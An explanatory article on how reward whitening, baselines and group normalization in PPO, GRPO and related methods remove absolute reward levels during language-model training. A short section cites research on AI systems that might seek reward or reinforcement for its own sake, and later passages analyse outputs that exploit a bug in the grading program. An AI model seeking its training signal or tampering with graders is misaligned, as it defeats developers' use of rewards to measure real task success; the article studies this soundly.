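# Reward whitening and batch normalization: how training removes absolute reward levels

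## What is the difference between reward and reinforcement?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluently and follow instructions. The model writes answers, which are scored, and the training code uses the scores to change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes.

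The *reward* (or raw score) is the number a grader gives an output. *Reinforcement* is how much a training step raises or lowers the probability that the model will produce that output. In the simplest systems, a bigger reward directly causes a bigger increase in probability. Most current systems adjust the reward first. A common method, which engineers call whitening, is to subtract the average reward of a set of outputs and divide by the standard deviation of those rewards. After whitening, a reward of 0.3 might raise an output's probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the other outputs scored.

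### One training step

The training code draws some prompts and has the model, called the *policy*, write one or more outputs for each. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt, from prompt to final output. A *batch* is the set of outputs whose rewards the code processes together for one update. A *group* is the set of outputs in the batch that answer the same prompt, and $G$ is the group's size. With eight prompts and four outputs for each, the batch holds 32 outputs in eight groups, and $G=4$.

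Developers then score each output. For matters of taste, such as whether a reply is helpful, they use a *reward model*, a second neural network that gives any output a number. They usually train it on human preferences between pairs of answers. For tasks with a right answer, a program checks the output and assigns the score. In the multiplication experiments of *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, an output scores 1 if it gives the exact product of two four-digit numbers and 0 otherwise. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject that the same training algorithms work in both cases, and only the source of the reward differs.

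The last part is the update. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the rule behind it for language models. In slightly shortened notation it reads:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,R(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Its symbols are:

- $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an output.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those parameters answers $x$ with $y$. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so this probability is a product with one factor per token. The logarithm turns the product into a sum.
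- $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is a list with one entry per parameter. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely.
- $R(x,y)$ is the reward.
- $\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}$ means the average over prompts and over the outputs the model would write for them.
- $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model earns at present, so $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in which that average grows fastest.

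The logarithm also makes it possible to estimate the gradient of the average reward by sampling. For a single prompt, the average reward is the sum over all possible outputs of probability times reward. Differentiating that sum gives each probability's gradient times its reward, which can't be added up over every text a model might write. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Sampling then accounts for the probability factor, because more probable outputs appear more often in the batch. The code never differentiates the reward, which enters only as a multiplier, so a pass/fail checker can supply it as well as a neural network can.

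In practice the code estimates the average from the $N$ outputs in a batch:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

and then moves the parameters a small step along $\hat g$. The size of the step is the learning rate. The number $w_i$ is the weight of output $i$, and in the plain version it is just the reward. Lambert reads the two factors as answers to two questions: the gradient answers "which action?" and the weight answers "how good was it?" A positive weight makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a weight of zero contributes nothing. Nearly everything that separates one algorithm in this family from another lies in how the code gets from $R$ to $w_i$.

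### Baselines, advantages and critics

If the raw reward is the weight, a checker that gives rewards of 0 or 1 never produces a negative weight, so no output's probability is pushed down directly. Bad outputs still become less likely, because probabilities must sum to one and raising some lowers others. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes that, on average, the policy gradient makes actions with above-average expected reward more likely and those below average less likely. But that average is over every possible output, and with raw rewards, the randomness in which outputs a single batch contains can easily hide the effect.

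The standard remedy is to subtract a second number, the *baseline* $b$, from the reward $r$. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined a family of learning rules called REINFORCE, in which the weight is $r-b$. One of Williams's examples of a baseline is a running average of past rewards, so the learner compares each result with its recent results. The difference $r-b$, often rescaled, is the *advantage*, and it replaces the reward as the weight $w_i$.

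(Anyone who goes back to the 1992 paper should know that Williams used "reinforcement" for the payoff itself, which is what everyone now calls the reward. Here the word always means the effect on probability.)

Subtracting a baseline does not bias the update, provided the baseline for an output does not depend on that output. Because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over outputs sampled from the model, and multiplying it by a fixed baseline $b$ still gives zero on average. The baseline does affect how noisy the estimate is.

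A common choice for $b$ is the average reward of the other outputs to the same prompt. Many systems use the average of the whole group instead, which breaks the condition above because each output's own reward is then part of its baseline. This is harmless, since Han and Hu show that the group average gives exactly the same update as the average of the others, scaled by $(G-1)/G$, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for that. Another common choice is a *critic*, or value function, which is an additional network that learns to predict the expected reward and so provides a baseline without needing several outputs per prompt.

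A small example shows the difference between reward and reinforcement. Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only two ways, A and B, each with a probability of 50%. A softmax over two adjustable numbers, one per answer, sets these probabilities. The grader gives A a reward of 0.9 and B a reward of 0.3, both positive. The code samples two outputs, averages their gradients and takes one step with a learning rate of 1.

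| Sampled outputs | Baseline | Weights | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | none | 0.9 and 0.3 | 43% |
| A and B | group average (0.6) | +0.3 and −0.3 | 43% |
| B and B | none | 0.3 and 0.3 | 57% |
| B and B | group average (0.3) | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| B and B | critic predicting 0.6 | −0.3 and −0.3 | 43% |

In the second row, B has a positive reward but a negative weight, so it becomes less likely. Its probability falls by the same amount in the first row, which has no baseline, because the sample contains A and B in the same proportions in which the model produces them, and the baseline's contributions therefore cancel. The baseline matters in the rows with two Bs. Raw rewards raise the probability of B, the worse answer, to 57% because A was not sampled. Subtracting the group average leaves the model unchanged because the group contains no other answer to compare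 with B. A critic that has learned the prompt's usual reward still lowers the probability of B.

Whether B is reinforced depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. If B, with its reward of 0.3, is grouped with an output that scored 0.1, the group average is 0.2, so B's weight is +0.1 and it becomes more likely. The sign of the reward doesn't determine the sign of the weight either. In a group with rewards of −0.3 and −0.9, the output at −0.3 has a weight of +0.3.

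In a real model, unlike in the toy example, outputs share parameters, so an update on one output also changes the probabilities of others. An output's advantage is therefore a good but imprecise guide to the reinforcement it receives.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms come up often in this literature. Both are policy gradient methods that use an advantage as the weight, and both limit how far a batch can move the model.

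*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Collecting rollouts takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several gradient steps on the same ones, which risks changing the model too much. To limit this, PPO tracks the ratio of an action's probability under the updated model to its probability when the rollout was collected. Once updates have pushed that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the action's term in the objective stops pushing it further. For a language model, an action is usually one token. If a token started with a probability of 10% and has a positive advantage, its own term stops pushing the probability up once it passes 12%. If the advantage is negative, the term stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 8%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random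 policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the version with this band averaged 0.82, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39. PPO usually takes its baseline from a critic.

The critic is the expensive part. For a language model it is typically a network about as large as the one in training, and it has to learn a prediction for every token although the reward normally arrives only at the last. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with it. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each question (64 in the original experiments) and computes

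$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

as the advantage of output $i$, giving that one number to every token in the output. It keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio. The division by the standard deviation is the scaling half of whitening. In the toy case it turns +0.3 and −0.3 into +1 and −1 (dividing by $G$ inside the standard deviation), and it would do the same if the two rewards had been 0.31 and 0.30. *DeepSeekMath* offers a further reason for comparing within the group: reward models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, so relative scores are the kind of information they hold.

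A group whose outputs all get the same reward contributes no gradient under this scheme. This happened in the multiplication experiments mentioned above whenever the samples for a problem were all right or all wrong. A model that gets a question right every time therefore receives a perfect reward on it but no reinforcement.

PPO with a critic was the dominant approach for years. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of training methods for language models, describes recent work as favouring critic-free methods such as GRPO.

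### Whitening rewards and batch normalization

People sometimes call the arithmetic on rewards "batch normalization", which can cause confusion with the neural network layer of that name. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the layer, which works on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes an input. For each activation, the layer subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation, as is done with rewards. It then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so that the network can restore the original level and spread if that helps. During training, gradients also pass back through the average and the standard deviation. After training, the layer uses fixed statistics, so an output no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

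Reward whitening happens outside the network, on one number per output, after the model has finished writing. Unlike batch normalization, it has no learned parameter to restore the average, no gradient flows through it, and it has no counterpart once the model is in use. The term is also narrower here than in Ioffe and Szegedy, where whitening included removing correlations between different activations. Each output has only one reward, so there are no correlations to remove.

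Both operations cancel any constant added to all their inputs, because they subtract the average. Ioffe and Szegedy noted this for batch normalization, so they dropped the constant that the network adds just before the normalization and used the learned shift in its place. With rewards, the constant that disappears is the general level of the scores.

### The score or its effect

The distinction matters because some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce a system that cares about the training signal for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, describes several forms this could take. Besides the familiar case of an AI that wants high reward, an AI might pursue high reinforcement on each individual action, or want its reward to be high relative to other attempts at the same input.

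Answer B in the toy case shows the difference between wanting reward and wanting reinforcement. Its reward was 0.3, but its weight was −0.3 when it was normalized with answer A. Only the weight depends on which other answers are in the group. If an agent did come to care about its training signal, would it care about the reward or about the reward's effect on training after normalization?

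## Why does a constant added to every reward disappear?

In the toy case with answers A and B, B had a reward of 0.3 and a weight of −0.3 when grouped with A. If the grader gave both answers ten extra points, B's weight would still be −0.3.

Whitening turns each reward $r_i$ in a batch of $n$ outputs into

$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},\qquad \bar r=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

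Here $\bar r$ is the average reward, $s$ is the population standard deviation, and $n$ is the number of outputs whitened together. The arithmetic is the same for a whole batch or a single group. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ and so shrinks every $z_i$ by the same factor, $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$.

Now replace every reward $r_i$ with $a\,r_i+b$, where $a$ is positive. The average becomes $a\bar r+b$, and the distance of each reward from the average becomes

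$$(a\,r_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)=a\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The constant $b$ has gone. All the distances are $a$ times as large as before, so the standard deviation is too, and

$$z_i'=\frac{a\,(r_i-\bar r)}{a\,s}=z_i$$

Subtracting the average removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. (If $a$ were negative, every $z_i$ would change sign, because a standard deviation can't be negative.)

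Here is the calculation for four small batches:

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Whitened values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, **3**, 6 | 3 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, **0**, +1.60 |
| 11, 12, **13**, 16 | 13 | 1.87 | −1.07, −0.53, **0**, +1.60 |
| 1, 2, **3**, 2 | 2 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, **+1.41**, 0 |
| **3**, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 1.12 | **−1.34**, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

The second batch is the first with 10 added to every reward, and the whitened values are identical. The output in bold has a reward of 3 in each of the other three batches, but its weight is zero in one, positive in another and negative in the last.

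Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this invariance in *SetGRPO*. They kept groups of a language model's answers fixed and transformed the rewards by halving them and subtracting 1, doubling them and adding 1, or tripling them and subtracting 2. They then compared the new weights and model updates with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The similarity was at least 0.9997 for the weights and 0.9995 for the updates, and the remaining differences were within numerical tolerance. The invariance is a mathematical identity, so the check shows that the training code follows the formula.

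### What whitening does not remove

Whitening removes only changes of the form $a\,r+b$. Squaring the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 gives 1, 4, 9 and 36, and the third output's whitened value drops from 0 to −0.25. Squaring preserves the ranking but changes the relative gaps.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of KAPPO, which adjusts rewards to put more training pressure on some prompts than on others. If the adjustment multiplies all of a prompt's rewards by the same number, GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. Centering the rewards without dividing them preserves the multiplier. If the adjustment is nonlinear, GRPO's whitening changes its effect but does not cancel it.

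The proof also assumes that the multiplier applies to the whole reward. Developers often build the reward by adding several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for readability. A constant added to either score adds the same constant to the total, so it still disappears. Multiplying only one of the scores changes their relative weights, and whitening the total can't undo that.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into Japanese using these two scores. Whitening the total favours whichever score varies more, which was readability in their training curves. With a Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. When the researchers whitened each score separately before adding them,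 readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66.

### Cancelling on average and cancelling in every batch

An offset cancels on average even if the code does no whitening, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the update. Suppose that every output to a prompt $x$ gets an extra reward $c$. The extra term in the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=c\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=c\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=c\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

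The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the sum has no gradient.

But this is an average over all the batches the model might have produced, and training uses the one batch it did produce. The toy case, with the same rewards (0.9 for A, 0.3 for B) and the same single training step as before, shows how much that matters. The last three columns give the probability of B, the worse answer, after that step, from a starting point of 50%:

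| Sampled outputs | Chance of this batch | Raw rewards | Rewards plus 10 | Rewards plus 10, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 25% | 29% | 0.002% | 50% |
| A and B | 50% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| B and B | 25% | 57% | 99.997% | 50% |

The offset of 10 pushes the model strongly towards A in the top row, equally strongly towards B in the bottom row, and has no effect in the middle row. Weighted by the probability of each batch, these pushes add up to zero, as derived. But one time in four, the first step reduces A's probability to about one in 30,000. The model then gives B, the worse answer, almost every time, so later batches will rarely contain an A to learn from.

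An offset, like a baseline, changes the noise in the gradient estimate but not its bias. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) shows that, as the estimate's own bias approaches zero, the constant to subtract for the lowest variance is the long-term average reward.

*Beyond Variance Reduction* shows that the choice of constant can affect more than the speed of learning. In bandit problems, where the learner makes a single choice and immediately gets a reward (as in the toy case), the baseline can determine whether an algorithm converges at all.

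Centering removes the offset exactly in every batch. The proof by subtraction works for any list of numbers, so it doesn't matter which outputs the model sampled or how probable they were. The offset must be the same for all the outputs that the code averages together, which is one reason some offsets still affect training. Code that divides by the standard deviation without subtracting the average doesn't remove the offset.

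Han and Hu showed that centering on the group average shrinks the average update only slightly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation as the step that changes the objective.

### Whitened rewards sum to zero

Adding up the whitened values of a batch gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i=\frac{\sum_i r_i-n\bar r}{s}=0$$

because $n\bar r$ is the sum of the rewards. If one output's weight goes up, the total weight of the others must go down by the same amount.

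Suppose that in the batch 1, 2, 3, 6 the best output had scored 10 instead of 6. Its whitened value would rise from 1.60 to 1.70, and the total for the other three would fall from −1.60 to −1.70. The output with a reward of 3 would go from 0 to −0.28, so training would make it less likely even though its reward had not changed. But the output with a reward of 1 would rise from −1.07 to −0.85, because dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks its distance from the average. With centering alone, each of the three would lose 1 point, a quarter of the 4 points added to the best output's reward.

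Every score therefore affects every weight. When Huang and colleagues ran the same grader twice on the same group of answers, they found that a change in one answer's score shifted the weights of the whole group. Sometimes the updates computed from the two sets of scores pointed in partly opposite directions (their inner product was negative).

The zero sum also means that a group gives no push to whatever its outputs all have in common. Suppose that all the answers to a prompt begin with the same sentence. The gradient for the tokens in that sentence is the same in each answer, so the update contains that gradient multiplied by the sum of the weights, which is zero. The sentence gets neither stronger nor weaker, whether the answers scored 0.1 or 0.9 on average. (This is exact for the simple estimator. GRPO as usually written divides each output's contribution by its length, so there the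 cancellation is exact only if the answers are equally long.)

### How large a weight can one output get?

Whitening also limits how much weight a single output can have. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this bound for GRPO in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*.

Call the largest whitened value $M$. Since all the values sum to zero, the other $n-1$ must sum to $-M$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $-M/(n-1)$ each, so their squares add up to at least $M^2/(n-1)$. The squares of all $n$ whitened values add up to exactly $n$, because dividing by $s$ makes their average square equal to 1. Therefore

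$$M^2+\frac{M^2}{n-1}\le n\quad\Longrightarrow\quad M\le\sqrt{n-1}$$

The ceiling on an output's weight is about 1.73 for a batch of 4, 2.65 for 8, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. An output reaches it when all the others have the same lower reward. For example, a single correct answer among 63 wrong ones with reward 0 gets a weight of 7.94, whether its own reward is 1 or a million.

With two outputs the ceiling is 1, so scaling gave +1 and −1 in the toy case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards in a group of two.

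Now suppose the model finds a bug in the grading program, and the last output in the batch 1, 2, 3, 6 gets a reward of a million instead of 6. If the raw reward were used as the weight, that output would have a weight of a million. With whitening, its weight only rises from 1.60 to 1.73, an increase of 8%. The effect on the other three outputs is much larger. The standard deviation is now about 433,000, so all three have a weight of about −0.58, and the difference between the outputs that scored 1 and 3 shrinks from 1.07 to 0.000005. The model now learns almost nothing from the batch about which of the honest answers is better. Li and colleagues show that, in general, as one reward grows without limit, its weight approaches $\sqrt{n-1}$, every other weight approaches $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, and the differences among the others go to zero.

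The ceiling limits how much each output can affect the update, but the update still reinforces tampering. If $k$ of the $n$ outputs exploit the bug, each of them gets a weight of about $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$. In a batch of 64, that weight is 7.94 when one output exploits the bug, 1 when half do, and 0.13 when 63 do. In the last case, the remaining output gets a weight of −7.94.

Li and colleagues also measured the flattening on saved data. They took 5,000 groups of 16 outputs, scored by a reward model, and shifted one reward at a time by up to 16 times the standard deviation of all the rewards in the dataset. The largest shift increased the denominator about 27-fold and shrank the differences among the untouched outputs to 3.6% of their original size. A shift of 4 standard deviations shrank them to 14.5%. The effect is this large partly because rewards vary much less within a group than across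 the dataset. The typical standard deviation within a group was 0.165, against 1.165 overall, so a reward can be fairly ordinary for the dataset and extreme for its group.

Replacing the average with an estimate that resists outliers did not help. It preserved only 3.5% of the differences, because the outlier still inflated the standard deviation. Compressing extreme distances from the center before computing the denominator preserved 52%.

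The same fix had a smaller effect on real training. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks by one percentage point, though accuracy fell on one of them. This suggests that outliers are a modest problem in ordinary training, although these runs did not include deliberate tampering.

### Equal and nearly equal rewards

If all the rewards in a batch are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Programmers avoid this by putting a small positive constant $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, in one of two places:

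$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon}}$$

*OnlineCache* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small network to decide when an image generator can reuse earlier computations, puts the small constant under the square root. The standard GRPO calculation in the tests by Li and colleagues adds $10^{-6}$ to the standard deviation itself. Both versions make the denominator positive, but the numerator is still zero, so every output gets a weight of zero.

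Offsets still cancel exactly, since adding a constant to every reward changes neither $r_i-\bar r$ nor $s$. Multipliers cancel only approximately, because multiplying every reward by $a$ also multiplies $s$ by $a$ but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which normalizes several rewards together, similarly warns that extra stabilizing terms in its denominator can break exact invariance. The ceiling still holds, because $\varepsilon$ can only shrink the whitened values toward zero.

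The constant has most effect when rewards are almost equal. The table shows the whitened value of the best output in a batch of four, with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$:

| Rewards | No constant | Added to $s$ | Under the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.001 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.00000001 | 1.73 | 0.007 | 0.000008 |

The difference in the last row is roughly the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Without the constant, an error that small would give one output the largest weight possible. The constant has a larger effect under the square root, where $10^{-6}$ acts like a minimum standard deviation of 0.001. That is a thousand times the minimum when the code adds the constant directly to the standard deviation.

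A difference of 0.001 is more likely to come from a small bonus than from a rounding error. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses agents that earn a bonus for predicting accurately, on top of the reward for completing a task. If every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and subtracting the average removes it. Once the bonus accounts for nearly all of the remaining spread, scaling enlarges that spread to full size, and the bonus's multiplier cancels out. Cutting the bonus to a tenth therefore changes nothing in these groups, unless the spread it creates becomes so small that $\varepsilon$ or some other difference between the attempts outweighs it.

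## Which steps in real training systems remove the average reward?

An offset in the rewards remains until some step subtracts a number that contains the same offset. This subtraction can happen in the reward model's output, in the batch of rewards, through the baseline, or in a final adjustment to the advantages. Engineers call steps in all of these places normalization, but one well-known step, called "reward whitening", doesn't remove the average.

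### OpenAI's 2019 code

In 2019 OpenAI trained a language model on human preferences to continue text in a positive or descriptive style, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hugging Face reimplemented the code, closely matching the original learning curves, and described it in detail in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The code normalizes three times, first in the reward model, then on the rewards, and then on the advantages.

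Reward models need their average score removed because training leaves the general level of their scores undetermined. A model that learns from pairs of answers only has to get the difference between two scores right. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts and trained each size of reward model with four random seeds. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on the validation data had a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while the scores within a single model had a standard deviation of only about 1.4.

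OpenAI's code sets the level by multiplying every raw score by a gain $g$ and adding a bias $b$:

$$r=g\,r_{\text{raw}}+b,\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sigma},\qquad b=-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

To find $\mu$ and $\sigma$, the code samples prompts from the task's dataset, has the original language model answer them, and takes the average and standard deviation of the reward model's scores. After normalization, those answers have an average reward of 0 and a variance of 1, so an answer with a reward of 0 is about as good as the original model's average answer. The code does this before and after training the reward model, then keeps the gain and bias fixed while the policy trains.

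This removes the offset the reward model learned, but it doesn't hold the average at zero. If the policy improves until its answers score 2 on average, the rewards average 2. The summarization replication only shifts the scores so that human-written reference summaries average 0. In both projects the position of zero matters, because some failed outputs get a fixed reward of −1.

### The `whiten` function

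During policy training, the code splits each batch into minibatches, the portions it uses for one gradient step each. It normalizes within a minibatch using a function called `whiten`, which has an option called `shift_mean`:

$$\operatorname{whiten}(v)_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{v_i-\bar v}{\sqrt{s^2+10^{-8}}} & \text{if shift\_mean is True}\\[2ex]\dfrac{v_i-\bar v}{\sqrt{s^2+10^{-8}}}+\bar v & \text{if shift\_mean is False}\end{cases}$$

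Here $\bar v$ is the average of the values and $s$ is their standard deviation. With the default, True, this is ordinary whitening. With False, the function divides out the spread and then puts the original average back. (Hugging Face's explanatory text has the option the wrong way round, but the code and its printed results agree with the formula above.)

Hugging Face's test case has nine rewards, from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. The second row below adds 10 to each of them:

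| Rewards | Average | `shift_mean=True` | `shift_mean=False` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.55 to 1.55, average 0 | 0.05 to 3.15, average 1.6 |
| 11.2 to 12.0 | 11.6 | −1.55 to 1.55, average 0 | 10.05 to 13.15, average 11.6 |

OpenAI's code calls the whitening function on rewards with `shift_mean=False`, so its "reward whitening" does not remove an offset. If every reward is raised by 10, the whitened rewards are also raised by 10.

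The offset also does some harm before it is removed, because the code whitens one reward per token rather than one per output. Every token gets a small penalty for drifting from the original model, but only the last token gets the reward model's score. An offset in the scores therefore raises only the last token's reward in each output, which increases the standard deviation that whitening divides by.

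Suppose two four-token outputs score 1 and 3, with no penalties. The token rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 3. Their standard deviation is 1, so the function returns them unchanged. If the scores were 11 and 13, the standard deviation would be 5.2, and the gap between the two outputs would shrink from 2 to 0.38. Later steps can undo the shrinkage only once the critic has learned the new level.

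### Critics and advantage whitening

The code next computes advantages, using a critic. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, give the standard formula, which starts from the critic's error at each token:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction given the text so far, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which OpenAI's code sets to 1. A token's advantage is the sum of its own error and all later ones, with the error $k$ tokens later weighted by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the sum equals the output's total remaining reward minus $V(s_t)$.

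A critic therefore subtracts an offset only after it has learned to predict it. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the critic's last layer starts with all its weights at zero, so its first predictions are zero and the whole offset goes into the advantages.

The code then calls `whiten` with its default setting on the advantages of all the tokens in the minibatch. This is the first step in policy training that is certain to make the average zero. It removes an offset completely if the offset reached every token equally, as it does when $\lambda=1$. The summarization replication uses $\lambda=0.95$, so with an untrained critic, a token 20 places before the end gets only 36% of the offset that the last token gets. Subtracting the average then leaves late tokens with too much weight and early ones with too little. This effect fades as the critic learns.

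### Comparing answers to the same prompt

GRPO whitens the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt. Since each group has its own average, this removes offsets that differ between prompts as well as any offset shared by the whole batch. If a grader scores poems generously and code harshly, GRPO's weights on the responses are the same as if the grader had been equally strict about both.

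Other methods center without scaling. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with two of them, RLOO and ReMax. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward, which is equivalent to group centering apart from a constant factor. ReMax subtracts the reward of a single extra answer, which the model generates by always picking the most probable next token. This also removes an offset, but the weights no longer have to sum to zero. If the sampled answers are all better than the extra one, they all get positive weights.

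In *Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning model from the AI company Mistral, an answer gets a reward of 0.1 for following the required format, another 0.9 if it is correct, and another 0.1 if the problem, the reasoning and the answer are all in the same language. Early in training, some answers in a group follow the format and others don't, so the 0.1 pushes the model towards the format. Once every answer in the group follows it, the 0.1 is an offset that group centering removes, so it no longer affects the update.

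### Comparing across the whole batch

Hu and colleagues designed REINFORCE++ to work with only one answer per prompt, which leaves no group to compare with. It whitens over the whole batch, $\mathcal D$:

$$A_i^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}(A\text{ over }\mathcal D)}{\operatorname{std}(A\text{ over }\mathcal D)+\varepsilon}$$

$A_i$ is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. With 1,024 or more answers in the batch, any one answer hardly affects the average or the standard deviation. An answer's weight is still relative to the batch average, which is close to the policy's current average over all prompts.

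For tasks where several answers per prompt help, a second version, REINFORCE++ with baseline, subtracts the group average first and then whitens the results over the whole batch. *Magistral* does almost the same over a minibatch. In both cases, whitening's subtraction of the mean changes little because each complete group already sums to zero. Whitening mainly adds a single divisor shared by all the prompts.

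The next table shows these schemes applied to two prompts with three answers each. One prompt is easy, with rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the other is hard, with rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Scheme | Weights, easy prompt | Weights, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group centering only | −0.10, 0, +0.10 | −0.30, 0, +0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.15, 0, +0.15 | −0.45, 0, +0.45 |
| Group whitening (GRPO) | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
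| Batch whitening (REINFORCE++) | +0.57, +0.85, +1.14 | −1.71, −0.85, 0 |
| Group centering, then batch scaling | −0.55, 0, +0.55 | −1.64, 0, +1.64 |

Adding 10 to all six rewards changes nothing in the table, while adding it only to the easy prompt's rewards changes only the fourth row. The easy answers in that row would all get weights of about +1 and the hard ones about −1. Batch whitening removes an offset that all prompts share but keeps the differences between prompts. Even without the extra 10, it reinforces the worst answer to the easy prompt and gives the best answer to the hard prompt a weight of zero.

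These differences between prompts add noise to each batch, but they do not change the direction of the average update, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't.

GRPO is the only scheme that gives the two prompts equal weight, even though the hard prompt's answers differ three times as much. Batch scaling multiplies every weight by the same number, so it acts like changing the learning rate. Group scaling uses a different multiplier for each prompt, so it changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

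Hu and colleagues also advise using rewards of −1 and 1 with plain REINFORCE++, while the version with a baseline works with either −1 and 1 or 0 and 1. Whitening alone would turn both pairs into the same weights, so the advice for plain REINFORCE++ is probably due to the drift penalty, which that version adds to the reward before whitening. Going from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the gap between right and wrong answers but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty is half as large relative to the gap.

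### The methods side by side

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, provide a recent example of centering without scaling. They trained four open models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on writing, instruction following and decision support. A language model scores each answer against a checklist written for the prompt and also gives it an overall score, while small programs check hard constraints such as length. The combined reward is between 0 and 1. The weight of an answer is

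$$A_i=6\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average over the 16 answers to the prompt. The 6 keeps the weights about as large as GRPO's would be. It has the same effect as dividing every group by a standard deviation of 0.17, whatever the group's real one is.

| Method | Set compared | Centered? | Scaled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model normalization, 2019 code | Answers from the original model | Once, before policy training | Once, before policy training |
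| Reward whitening, 2019 code | All tokens in a minibatch | No, the average goes back in | Yes |
| Advantage whitening, 2019 code | All tokens in a minibatch | Yes | Yes |
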